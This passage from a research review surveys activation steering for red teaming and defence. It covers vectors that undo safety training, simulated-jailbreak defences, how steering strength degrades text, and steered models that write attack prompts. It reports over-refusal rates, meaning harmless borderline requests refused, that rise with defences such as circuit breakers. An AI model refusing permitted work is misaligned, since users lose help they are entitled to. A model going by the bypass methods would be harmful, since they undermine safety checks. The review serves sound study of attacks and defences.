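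It is surprising that a formatting vector has this effect. Xiong and colleagues suggest that it changes how the reply begins. Apologies usually come at the start of a reply, and a model that has opened with a bracket instead tends to continue what it has started. To test this, they compared the steered and unsteered models' next-token probabilities on a fixed set of harmful replies. The probabilities differed most over the first few tokens. Gu and colleagues found that the difference grew as the reply went on, but the two replies they compared were also becoming less alike.

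Xiong and colleagues report that adding harmful prompts to the data used to compute the vector reduces the effect, but they call this result preliminary. They recommend that developers run safety tests on the steered model and repeat them whenever the vector or its strength changes.

### Whether any prompt could do the same

When a developer deploys a steered model, the failures that Xiong and colleagues found are ordinary vulnerabilities, because every user talks to the edited model. The case is harder when the model is deployed without an edit, because its users can only type prompts.

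Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, give the best argument for taking such failures seriously. Nobody can try every prompt, so a prompt search gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave. Evaluators can test models with attacks stronger than a user's, as engineers test buildings under heavier loads than they expect in use. The MELBO author suggests more specifically that a vector which undoes safety training may reveal a "mode" that a determined prompt writer could also reach.

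Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that the inference from edits to prompts does not hold. They prove that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the hidden states that steering produces. The proof has four steps:

1. A model accepts prompts up to some maximum length, so there are finitely many. The hidden states they produce are separate points in a continuous space.
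2. For two prompts s and s', let g be the squared distance between the steered state for s and the ordinary state for s'. The states coincide only if g = 0.
3. In a transformer with smooth activation functions, g is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, a set that a random draw has no chance of hitting.
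4. The authors construct weights for which g is not zero. For random initial weights, the probability of a match is therefore zero, and an earlier result extends this to trained models.

The proof covers random steering vectors and vectors computed as a difference of means. An attacker could choose a vector that forces a match at one token, but the states at the next token would almost surely differ.

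The theorem holds for exact equality, but it proves less about safety than it seems to, because it applies to vectors of any size. Suppose hidden states have one dimension and the only three possible prompts produce 0.31, 1.27 and 2.84. Adding 0.000001 to the first gives a state that no prompt produces, yet the reply would almost certainly be the same. Mishra and colleagues leave open the question that matters for safety, which is whether a prompt can produce a state close enough to the edited one to cause the same behaviour.

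Their experiments test more directly whether prompts can reach the steered states. On three models, they tried to recover a prompt from the steered states token by token, and separately put long series of examples before the request. Neither method produced states close to the steered ones, and the prompts recovered from the nearest tokens did not reproduce the steered replies. These results show only that two particular searches failed. Akar's search worked better for answering in German than for avoiding refusals, which suggests that reachability may vary by behaviour.

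The size of the perturbation should also matter. A small perturbation seems much more likely to resemble the effect of a prompt than one as long as the hidden state, as in Gu and colleagues' attack. Researchers could measure how far real jailbreak prompts move the hidden state of a request, and count only failures that need a perturbation no larger than that.

### Failures that may not be failures

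Some perturbed replies that a judge labels unsafe may just be confused text that it mistakes for compliance. The steering audit guards against this by giving its judge a third category for incomprehensible replies. Gu and colleagues instruct their judge to count nonsense as safe, which helps only if the judge recognizes the nonsense.

Their perplexity figures do not show how coherent the replies were. On Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, mean perplexity rose from 4.0 to 7.8 with the perturbation, which is compatible with readable text. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 885.6 to 701.6. A model should assign high probability to its own unperturbed replies, so either a few extreme cases dominate the average or the measurement is wrong. Human ratings of coherence and harm for a sample of perturbed replies would be more informative.

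### Evidence that would connect edits to prompts

Che and colleagues looked for a connection across models. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used eight methods to make it unlearn hazardous biology, saving versions at several stages of training. Adding one version from another team gave them 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that change the prompt and six that tamper with the model, including fine-tuning it and perturbing its hidden states.

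Models that were more vulnerable to perturbed hidden states also tended to be more vulnerable to the best prompt attack. Three factors explained 89% of the variation in success across all 11 attacks, so resistance to one kind of attack is a fairly good predictor of resistance to others. However, all the models were derived from one original model, and many are checkpoints from the same training run, so the correlation may partly reflect how far training had progressed.

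In tests on the best version from each unlearning method, the strongest prompt attack raised accuracy on biology questions by 1 to 14 points, and the strongest tampering attack raised it by 8 to 47. Che and colleagues treat fine-tuning attacks as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts might achieve, but most of the gap could be knowledge that no prompt would ever bring out. Much of the recovery from tampering also came from fine-tuning, which changes weights rather than hidden states.

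A correlation between models does not show that any particular failure has a matching prompt. One could test this by running the same prompt attacks on the unedited model with two groups of requests, those on which a small perturbation makes the model fail and those on which it does not. If the attacks succeeded much more often on the first group, perturbations would be a useful guide to where prompts will succeed, even if the prompts and perturbations never produced matching hidden states. Another test is to train a model only on failures found through perturbations and check whether it also resists unseen jailbreak prompts.

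### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of this last test in *Steering Beyond the Support*. They started from the premise that defences trained on known jailbreaks often fail on new ones. When they trained an existing defence, AlphaSteer, on GCG attacks alone, Mistral-7B's mean StrongREJECT score was 8.8 out of 100 on GCG but 32.3 on five other kinds of jailbreak.

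They therefore simulate jailbreaks without using any jailbreak prompts. They take the hidden state of a plain harmful request that the model refuses, h_r, and add a learned direction v of length 1, scaled by R:

h_sim = h_r + Rv

The directions come from a successor to the MELBO objective. Of 128 directions, an average of 62 to 94 produced a harmful reply to a given request, depending on the model. The directions were almost perpendicular to one another, but the replies could still be similar. In the published example, a question about easily stolen cars, four directions all made the model comply, and the replies differed mainly in how they began.

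The defence is another activation edit. A small network f assigns a number to every hidden state and learns to give refusals higher values than other states. During use, the defence moves the hidden state h in small steps in the direction that raises f fastest:

h → h + η∇f(h)

With h = (1, 2), a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) and a step size η of 0.5, the new state is (1.3, 2.4). Training makes the gradient large for simulated jailbreaks and close to zero for harmless requests, so that the defence barely changes the hidden states of harmless requests.

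The two parts train against each other. In the inner step, the directions v change to produce states where the gradient is small and the defence has little effect. In the outer step, f changes to correct those states. LAPT instead uses random noise that does not adapt to the model's progress, and it changes the target's own weights.

Chen and colleagues tested the defence on six kinds of real jailbreak. The table compares it with circuit breakers, an earlier defence that trains a model so that its hidden states become meaningless when it starts a harmful reply. "Over-refusal" is the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refuses.

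| Target | Defence | Mean StrongREJECT score (0–100) | Over-refusal | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 14.93 | 7.4% | 78.3% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.85 | 49.0% | 76.7% |
| | Simulated jailbreaks | 4.01 | 16.6% | 77.0% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 59.72 | 1.7% | 43.0% |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.42 | 83.3% | 42.8% |
| | Simulated jailbreaks | 5.26 | 20.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 33.27 | 4.6% | 89.9% |
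| | Circuit breakers | 5.70 | 35.5% | 84.8% |
| | Simulated jailbreaks | 4.46 | 23.3% | 85.9% |

The gains in safety are large, similar to those of the best existing defences. The main advantage over those defences is lower over-refusal, although over-refusal still rises to between two and twelve times its original level. Part of this advantage may come from the training data, which included 500 borderline requests from the same benchmark that the team used to measure over-refusal. General ability suffers less. Qwen loses four points on GSM8K, and the other models lose about one point or less.

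Like LAPT, the earlier method of latent adversarial training teaches a model to stay safe when its hidden states are perturbed. Models trained with the earlier method had over-refusal rates of 28% to 38% in the same tests. This is a reason to suspect that LAPT also causes over-refusal, which its evaluation did not measure.

An attacker who can optimize against the defence does somewhat better. On Mistral-7B, GCG scored 63.34 without the defence and 7.10 with it. The score rose to 12.55 when GCG searched for strings with the defence active, and to 15.54 when the search also targeted states that the defence corrects poorly. These adaptive tests covered only one attack on one model.

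The results matter for the dispute about prompts because training used only perturbed states, yet the defence still worked against real jailbreaks. To explain this, Chen and colleagues measured how much of a simulated state lies in the ten main directions of variation among the hidden states of real jailbreaks. As this share grew during training, the jailbreak scores fell. When the team removed the adversarial part of the inner step, the share stayed low and the scores fell much less. The comparison is good evidence that suitably chosen perturbations can replace prompts during training.

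The measure does not show that a prompt can produce every simulated state. It uses only the 20 simulated states that best match each kind of jailbreak, so most of the others could be far from anything a prompt produces. Chen and colleagues call it a proxy, not a causal proof. The rise in over-refusal also suggests that part of the protection comes from a tendency to refuse when hidden states are unfamiliar, whether or not they resemble those of a jailbreak.

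## How steering strength affects text quality, and what limits the damage

An edit to a model's hidden states must be strong enough to change the output but not so strong that it ruins the text. NDR's prompts become more alike as its edit gets stronger, and some of the "unsafe" replies from edited targets may be gibberish that a judge misread. Researchers have measured this trade-off mostly on ordinary text, such as summaries and chat replies, and rarely on test cases, so not all of the results apply to red teaming.

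### Why a strong edit damages text

During training, a model's later layers learn to process the hidden states that its earlier layers produce from real text. A small edit keeps a hidden state close to these, but a large one can push it far outside their range, where the later layers haven't been trained to produce sensible output. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, give this as the likely reason why strong steering severely degrades summaries.

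Errors can also build up as the text grows. Each token becomes context for the next, so one odd word makes another more likely, and most methods repeat the edit at every new token. If each token had a 1% chance of making the text incoherent, a 20-token question would stay coherent 82% of the time, but a 300-token reply only 5%.

A single edit seems to have little lasting effect. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, edited the hidden state at one token position and recorded which sparse features were active afterwards. The edit had a clear effect in every later layer tested, but hardly any of it remained at the next token, apart from an overlap created by the measurement. It made little difference whether the model continued from the word it had chosen under the edit or from a prepared one. If feedback causes the breakdown, the feedback probably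 requires repeated edits or a run of odd words. Morise measured only how close the features were to those of certain sets of questions, so the experiment could have missed other kinds of damage.

### What theory predicts as strength grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out how next-token probabilities change with strength in a model simple enough to solve exactly. The edit adds αv just before the final matrix, and v is a difference of means. Their proofs make four assumptions:

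- Each concept is a separate set of tokens, as if one concept were all the lower-case letters and another all the upper-case ones.
- Each context contains tokens from only one concept.
- A token has one fixed probability after contexts of its own concept and a lower one after all others.
- The model has learned these probabilities perfectly.

They acknowledge that the first two are unrealistic, but these assumptions let them study strength separately from everything else.

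Let M(z) be token z's average log-probability after the positive contexts minus its average after the negative ones. In this model, steering multiplies each token's probability by exp(αM(z)) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose the target concept is joy, and M is 2 for "ecstatic", 1 for "happy" and 0 for every other word.

| Strength α | "Ecstatic" | "Happy" | Other words | Both joy words |
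|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% | 49% |
| 2 | 59% | 24% | 17% | 83% |
| 3 | 84% | 13% | 3% | 97% |

"Happy" becomes more likely up to a strength of about 1.4, then less likely because "ecstatic" has a higher M and gains faster. According to the theorems, most tokens follow this pattern of rising to a peak and then declining. Tokens of the target concept peak later than other tokens, and only those with the highest M keep rising. The total probability of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, while most other concepts eventually fall towards zero.

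The concept therefore keeps getting stronger even as the model narrows its output to very few words. A measure of joy alone would improve steadily up to the point where the model repeats "ecstatic" over and over.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also calculate the effect on cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Here it measures how well the steered model predicts ordinary text. For small strengths, the increase is

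ΔCE ≈ ½Vα²,

where V is the variance of M(z) over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. Doubling a small strength therefore makes the loss about four times as large. In the joy example, the loss is about 0.0015 at a strength of 0.1 and 0.0062 at 0.2. That steering always makes predictions worse is almost built into the assumptions, since no change can improve a model that is already perfect. The more useful result is that the first small steps cost very little.

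In a real transformer, the damage eventually levels off. The model rescales its hidden states to a standard size before computing the scores, so mainly their direction matters. As α grows, the direction of h + αv approaches that of v, until the prompt no longer affects the output and increasing α further barely makes the text worse.

The team tested these predictions on eleven language models, ranging from a few million to several billion parameters, with twelve concepts such as joy, evil and mathematics. At each strength, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. They also measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. As strength increased, the probability of most concept-related tokens rose and then fell. Cross-entropy followed the predicted curve at strengths near zero, then levelled off. How often the concept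 appeared mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions that included cases where a punctuation mark became the most likely token and the output degenerated.

One suggested way to choose a steering strength has two steps. The first is to find the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, for example because it no longer depends on the prompt. The second is to search below that strength for the value that makes the concept most present while keeping the rise in cross-entropy within a set limit. The best strength also varies from prompt to prompt, so a single value for a whole set of requests is a compromise.

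### Steered summaries and personas

Braun and colleagues tested steering on summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, using thirteen models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They steered topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity at strengths from −5 to 5. Each steering vector was a difference of means over 100 pairs of contrasting texts. They usually scored 250 summaries per setting for the target property, perplexity, repetition and similarity to a reference summary.

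Steering changed the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries, but quality dropped substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the edit, such as happy events that were not in the article, and at higher strengths they repeated words associated with the steering direction. Sentiment vectors led to more invented facts than readability vectors, presumably because a summary can be made simpler without changing its content. Larger models still wrote coherent, faithful summaries at strengths that badly damaged the output of smaller ones.

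Toxicity was much harder to produce. In Llama 8B, it hardly appeared below a strength of 2, but text quality fell at strengths above 1. When toxic words did appear, they often came in incoherent loops. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which the edit has to overcome.

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) covered many more behaviours on one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its 50 targets included personality traits, harmful tendencies, formatting habits, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100.

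| | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 49.3 | about 88 |
| Relevance to the question | 44.0 | 78.6 and 82.4 |
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The first two rows are averages over all behaviours, and their relevance scores for prompting come from two different models. The other rows show how strongly the text showed the target behaviour, with prompting scores for the same Llama model. Steering did slightly better than prompting on personality traits and harmful tendencies, but much worse on characters that require particular knowledge. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can shift how a model writes but can't supply facts about Marie Curie's life.

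The coherence score of 49.3 is hard to interpret because the paper does not report which steering strengths produced it. In a separate sweep over strengths from 1 to 20, coherence fell steadily and approached zero at the highest strengths. If the average includes many of these strong edits, a well-chosen strength would score considerably higher. The two sets of results also differ on stock characters, which reached higher peaks than personality traits in the sweep but scored lower in the comparison with prompting.

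As steering strength increased in the sweep, the target behaviour first strengthened and then faded. The theory predicts that the target concept keeps growing, but it measures the concept by word probabilities, while a judge has to recognize a vegan or a pirate in the text and can't do so once the text is incoherent. Braun and colleagues' topic scores also fell at a strength of 5.

Bas and Novak also found that using more examples to build a vector helped, because the vector could then be applied at higher strengths before text quality collapsed. A larger sample averages out accidental differences between the positive and negative examples, so the vector pushes less in irrelevant directions. The size of the gap between the two sets did not predict how well a vector performed (correlation of −0.045).

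Steering strengths can't be compared across studies because the vectors have different lengths. Braun and colleagues see serious damage above a strength of 2, while Taimeskhanov and colleagues plot strengths of up to 200.

### Steered questions

Morise's main experiment comes closest to writing test cases. A model receives a topic and writes one question to deepen the discussion. The prompt does not specify the kind of question, so only the edit pushes the model towards one of seven types, such as questions about causes or alternatives.

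The edit uses sparse autoencoder features. For each question type, Morise measured how often every feature was active in 10,000 to 16,000 example questions. An algorithm then adds features one at a time, choosing the one expected to bring the model's pattern of active features closest to the pattern for that type. It skips features that would move the pattern too far from that of questions in general, a comparison that SFPF does not make.

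Another language model judged 200 questions per setting, identifying the type of each question and scoring its fluency and form from 0 to 5. The next table shows the share of questions of the intended type for Gemma-2-9B. The steering column is for the later of the two layers that Morise tried. The average fluency and form score was at least 4.9 in every cell.

| Type of question | Steering | Prompting |
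|---|---|---|
| Criteria | 80.0% | 97.5% |
| Causes or background | 100.0% | 94.0% |
| Scope | 92.5% | 25.5% |
| Consequences | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Implementation | 100.0% | 75.0% |
| Evidence or examples | 99.5% | 91.0% |
| Alternatives | 94.0% | 91.0% |

Steering beats a direct instruction on five of the seven types with almost no loss of fluency. However, for each type, Morise reports the best of up to 34 combinations of strength and budget, chosen on the same 200 topics, while the instruction was apparently tried only once.

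Results on Llama 3.1 8B varied more between question types. With a minimum score of 4.5, steering reached 85.0% for questions about evidence, compared with 54.5% for prompting. For questions about causes, steering reached 44.0%, compared with 85.5% for prompting. Fluency began to fall at lower steering strengths for these two types than for the others. Morise suggests that this is because the unsteered model rarely asks such questions, so the edit has to push it further from its usual output.

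For most types, as strength increased, the share of correct questions rose at first while fluency stayed high, and fluency fell only at higher strengths. This suggests that a moderate edit can change the questions a model generates without making them worse. But the judge did not score whether the questions stayed on the given topic, and Morise did not measure how much they differed from one another.

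### When perplexity misses the damage

Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) show in *Steering at the Source* that neither perplexity nor accuracy on a knowledge test is enough to establish that an edit has done no harm, although many papers on steering use them as evidence of this. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and helpless ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored the coherence of the replies from 0 to 100.

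Coherence collapsed faster when a persona was amplified than when it was suppressed. In Qwen, perplexity rose by a similar amount in both directions, so it did not reflect this difference. In Llama, perplexity rose more with amplification and roughly followed the loss of coherence. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.5% for five of the six personas, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on a test of instruction following declined somewhat, but only after coherence had begun to collapse.

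The MMLU result makes sense because a multiple-choice answer needs only a letter, which leaves little room for errors to build up. Perplexity fails because repetitive text is easy to predict, and so is a fluent sentence about something that never happened. Invented facts, the first stage of damage that Braun and colleagues describe, may therefore leave perplexity almost unchanged.

Part of the mismatch arises because the judge's coherence score covers clarity, confusion and the absence of invented information, and perplexity cannot measure all of these. One of the six personas also makes things up, so successfully steering towards it should lower the coherence score. Izawa and colleagues report that the judge's ratings agree with human ones, which makes the overall pattern more credible.

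### Restoring the length of the hidden state

Adding a vector usually changes both the direction and the length of a hidden state. Norm restoration corrects the length. After the edit, it multiplies the new state by the ratio of the old length to the new one:

h'' = h' × ‖h‖ / ‖h'‖

Adding 2 × (1, 0) to h = (3, 4), which has length 5, gives (5, 4), which has length 6.40. Multiplying the result by 5/6.40 gives about (3.90, 3.12), which restores the length to 5 and keeps the new direction.

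Length matters because later layers add their own output to the residual stream, and the same addition turns a long vector less than a short one. For example, if a later layer adds (−3, 0), the unedited state (3, 4) turns by 37°. After a strong edit of 10 × (1, 0), the state is (13, 4), and the same addition turns it by only 5°. Scaling the edited state back to its original length of 5 gives (4.78, 1.47), which the addition turns by 22°. The later layers then have more of their usual influence and may correct some of the damage.

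Norm restoration doesn't recover the parts of the original hidden state that a strong edit overwhelms. In the last example, the second coordinate has fallen from 4 to 1.47, and it approaches zero as the strength grows. The method therefore prevents hidden states from having an unusual length, but not an unusual direction.

There is little direct evidence that norm restoration helps. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses it in every steered run, together with clamping and a penalty on repeated words, so we can't tell from its main results what each of the three contributes.

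### Limiting or setting the projection

The projection of a hidden state h onto a steering direction v̂ of length 1 is h·v̂, which measures how much of that direction h already contains. A fixed edit adds the same amount to every token's hidden state, even when the projection is already large. Clamping limits the projection. For example, if the direction is (1, 0) and the limit is 7, an edit of 4 moves (6, 4) to (7, 4) instead of (10, 4).

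Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, go further and edit a token only if it needs it. They train a linear classifier to separate, for example, honest from dishonest answers. Its decision boundary corresponds to a projection m, and they leave every token above m unchanged. They tried two edits for tokens with a projection ρ below m:

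- Steering to a target moves the projection to a set value s, typical of good examples: h' = h + (s − ρ)v̂.
- Mirroring moves it to the same distance on the other side of the boundary: h' = h + 2(m − ρ)v̂. The method can also scale this step up or down.

With v̂ = (1, 0), m = 2 and s = 5, the edits work out as follows:

| Hidden state | Fixed edit of 4 | Steering to a target | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
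| (0, 4) | (4, 4) | (5, 4) | (4, 4) |
| (1.9, 4) | (5.9, 4) | (5, 4) | (2.1, 4) |
| (6, 4) | (10, 4) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |

The fixed edit pushes the third token far beyond the boundary, although it was already well above it. Mirroring barely changes the second token, which was almost at the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then used three steering methods to restore honesty or compassion. The methods worked about equally well on single replies, with coherence between about 87 and 95 out of 100. This similarity is partly due to the team choosing settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence.

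Other tests showed larger differences. The fixed edit lowered scores on all three general benchmarks, while mirroring preserved them best. In conversations of five or ten turns, the fixed edit caused the most repetition and mirroring the least. Coherence also declined over the ten turns of the compassion test with the fixed edit, but it held up with the other two methods. This fits the idea that damage accumulates as a model reads its own steered text.

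Steering to a target lowered benchmark scores in one case, when the team steered Llama towards honesty. Many tokens in ordinary, neutral text fell near or below the boundary, so the method moved them all the way to the target even though they needed no correction. The examples used to set the boundary contained honest and dishonest answers but no neutral text, so the boundary was a poor guide to which neutral tokens needed steering.

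Braun and colleagues tried a similar rule, which skips any token whose projection is already beyond the average for positive examples. With Gemma 4B, this reduced the damage to text quality in every reported setting. It weakened control over readability on all three datasets, but not control over the sentiment of chat summaries.

### Steering some of the tokens

Eshraghi and colleagues used an even simpler rule, which applied the edit at each token with probability p and otherwise left the hidden state unchanged. They used sparse autoencoder features to make Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B less toxic, or to make them express fear or sadness.

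On Llama, steering half the tokens kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. For the two emotions, steering 70% of the tokens kept over 75% of the effect. Perplexity and repetition increased with the share of steered tokens, though the main paper plots these only for toxicity on Gemma.

It is less clear that skipping tokens is what preserves fluency. The team chose the strength for steering every token and kept it fixed as p changed, so with p = 0.5 the average push was half as large. If half the push keeps 95% of the effect, the original strength may have been higher than necessary. Steering every token at half strength might then preserve fluency equally well, but the main paper doesn't report this comparison. The team found that the best strength rises as p falls, which suggests strength and p can partly substitute for each other.

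They also tried steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, using one random draw per sequence to decide whether to steer it. The average effect was smaller at the same p. With p = 0.5, half the sequences received no edit, so the smaller average does not show that early tokens are a poor place to steer.

### Editing selected attention heads

Izawa and colleagues change the location of the edit instead of its size. An attention layer has several heads that gather information from other positions in parallel, and the layer adds up their outputs. The team argues that a steering vector computed in the residual stream contains much unrelated information from earlier layers, which the edit also amplifies.

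To find a better place to steer, they computed a separate persona vector at each layer's attention and MLP outputs. In both models, the vector in the residual stream turned sharply after one attention layer and then hardly changed. They scored each head in that layer by the dot product of its contribution with the layer's total persona vector. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas. On Qwen, they also set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads in this layer and two other layers to zero, one after another. The model largely stopped following instructions to adopt a persona, but its coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable.

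They then compared steering at five places by the average persona score each could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. This is fairer than comparing them at a single strength. For the humorous persona in Qwen, steering the three heads scored 60.7, compared with 17.8 for steering the residual stream after the MLP, the usual place. Steering the heads did best in 11 of 12 tests on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama.

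The three exceptions on Llama are particularly relevant to red teaming because they involved amplifying the evil, sycophantic and fabricating personas. In these cases, editing the residual stream after the attention layer worked better than editing the three heads. For fabrication, it scored 56.3, compared with 38.5 for the heads. Izawa and colleagues conclude that harmful replies involve more than style and depend on parts of the model beyond these heads. In two larger models, they found such heads in several layers instead of one, so the method may need more work for those models.

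### Keeping the edit on its target

An edit can also change properties of the text that nobody meant to change, even when the text is fluent. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026) study this spillover by steering answers about climate policy towards four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations.

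Spillover occurs when steering directions overlap. Suppose two values have the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Adding d₁ also moves the hidden state by 0.6 along d₂. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues collect the dot products of all the directions in a matrix G and multiply the requested strengths by its inverse. In the example, a request for the first value alone becomes

1.56d₁ − 0.94d₂ = (1, −0.75),

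which moves the state by 1 along d₁ and by 0 along d₂.

They tested the correction on Llama-3.2-3B with 200 questions. Judges decided whether the steered or unsteered answer emphasized a given value more, so a 50% win rate for steered answers means no effect. With the team's main type of steering vector, the correction lowered the average win rate for the three unintended values from 49.4% to 42.9%. It raised the win rate for the intended value only from 55.2% to 56.8%, so the effect on that value was still mild.

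Making steering more precise by removing the overlap between two directions requires a larger edit. In the example, the corrected vector has length 1.25 instead of 1. If the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8, the length would be 1.67. Pan and colleagues found similarities of 0.70 to 0.85 between their values in a related model, so removing the overlap can account for part of the edit size a model can tolerate.

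Spillover is not always this strong. Braun and colleagues found that steering towards toxicity also made summaries more negative, but their other vectors generally had little effect on unrelated properties. Readability and sentiment presumably have less in common than two views on climate policy, which may explain the difference.

### Adding a prompt to a moderate edit

Steering and prompting can also work together, but Braun and colleagues first compared them separately. The next table shows average scores for Llama 1B on news articles. Sentiment scores run from −1 to 1, and topic and toxicity scores run from 0 to 1.

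| Property | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Steering, strength 1 | Steering, strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

A steering strength of 1 has about the same effect as an encouraging prompt. A strength of 2 has a much larger effect but begins to damage the text. In larger models, steering and prompting gave similar control, and prompting had almost no effect on text quality.

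Combining prompting with steering gave stronger control than either alone. In Gemma 12B, an encouraging or discouraging prompt combined with a steering strength of 0.5 moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in the intended direction. Steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. The combination also made Llama 3B produce toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown in the text, which steering alone could not do.

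Adding a prompt to steering can help preserve text quality if it allows a weaker edit to achieve the same effect. But when Braun and colleagues steered a small Qwen model towards a topic at strengths above 1, adding the prompt lowered quality more than steering alone did.

### What applies to test cases

Of these studies, only Morise's resembles writing test cases, and its questions are harmless. None of them measures attack success or output diversity. A writer model should still follow the same general pattern, tolerating edits up to some strength and then deteriorating quickly, because it has the same architecture and generates text in the same way. The exact limit probably won't carry over, since it varies with the model, the property and the steering vector.

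Steering a writer model with safety training may resemble the toxicity experiments more than the sentiment ones, because that training discourages writing hostile or deceptive prompts. The steering vector would then need to be stronger and would damage the text more. Adding a written instruction should help. STAR already combines its edit with one, and its variance-matched sampling keeps the edits to a typical size.

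Errors have little room to build up in a test case of one or two sentences, which may be one reason why Morise's questions stayed fluent. They have more room in STAR's descriptions, which are about 100 words long, although an unsteered model writes the final prompt from them.

Just as steered summaries contained invented facts, a model that departs from its source to satisfy an edit may produce a fluent prompt with a different intent. Perplexity would not detect this, so a team needs to check each prompt's intent separately. The narrower word choice in steered text also suggests that strong edits make prompts more alike, as happened in NDR's µ sweep. But the set could still be varied if each prompt gets a different steering vector, as in STAR.

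The remedies differ in how easily a red team could use them. Norm restoration and steering a random share of tokens work with any vector. Steering to a target and mirroring require labelled examples on both sides of a boundary, which STAR's randomly sampled vectors lack. Editing selected heads also requires contrasting examples, and it was weakest at amplifying harmful traits in Llama.

When a team edits the target model instead, a stable MMLU score does not show that the replies are still coherent.

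A team can find a suitable strength by generating prompts for the same requests at several strengths, including zero. At each strength, it would record attack success, intent, coherence and the distance between prompts for the same request. NDR's µ sweep comes closest to this, but it lacks direct measures of intent and coherence.
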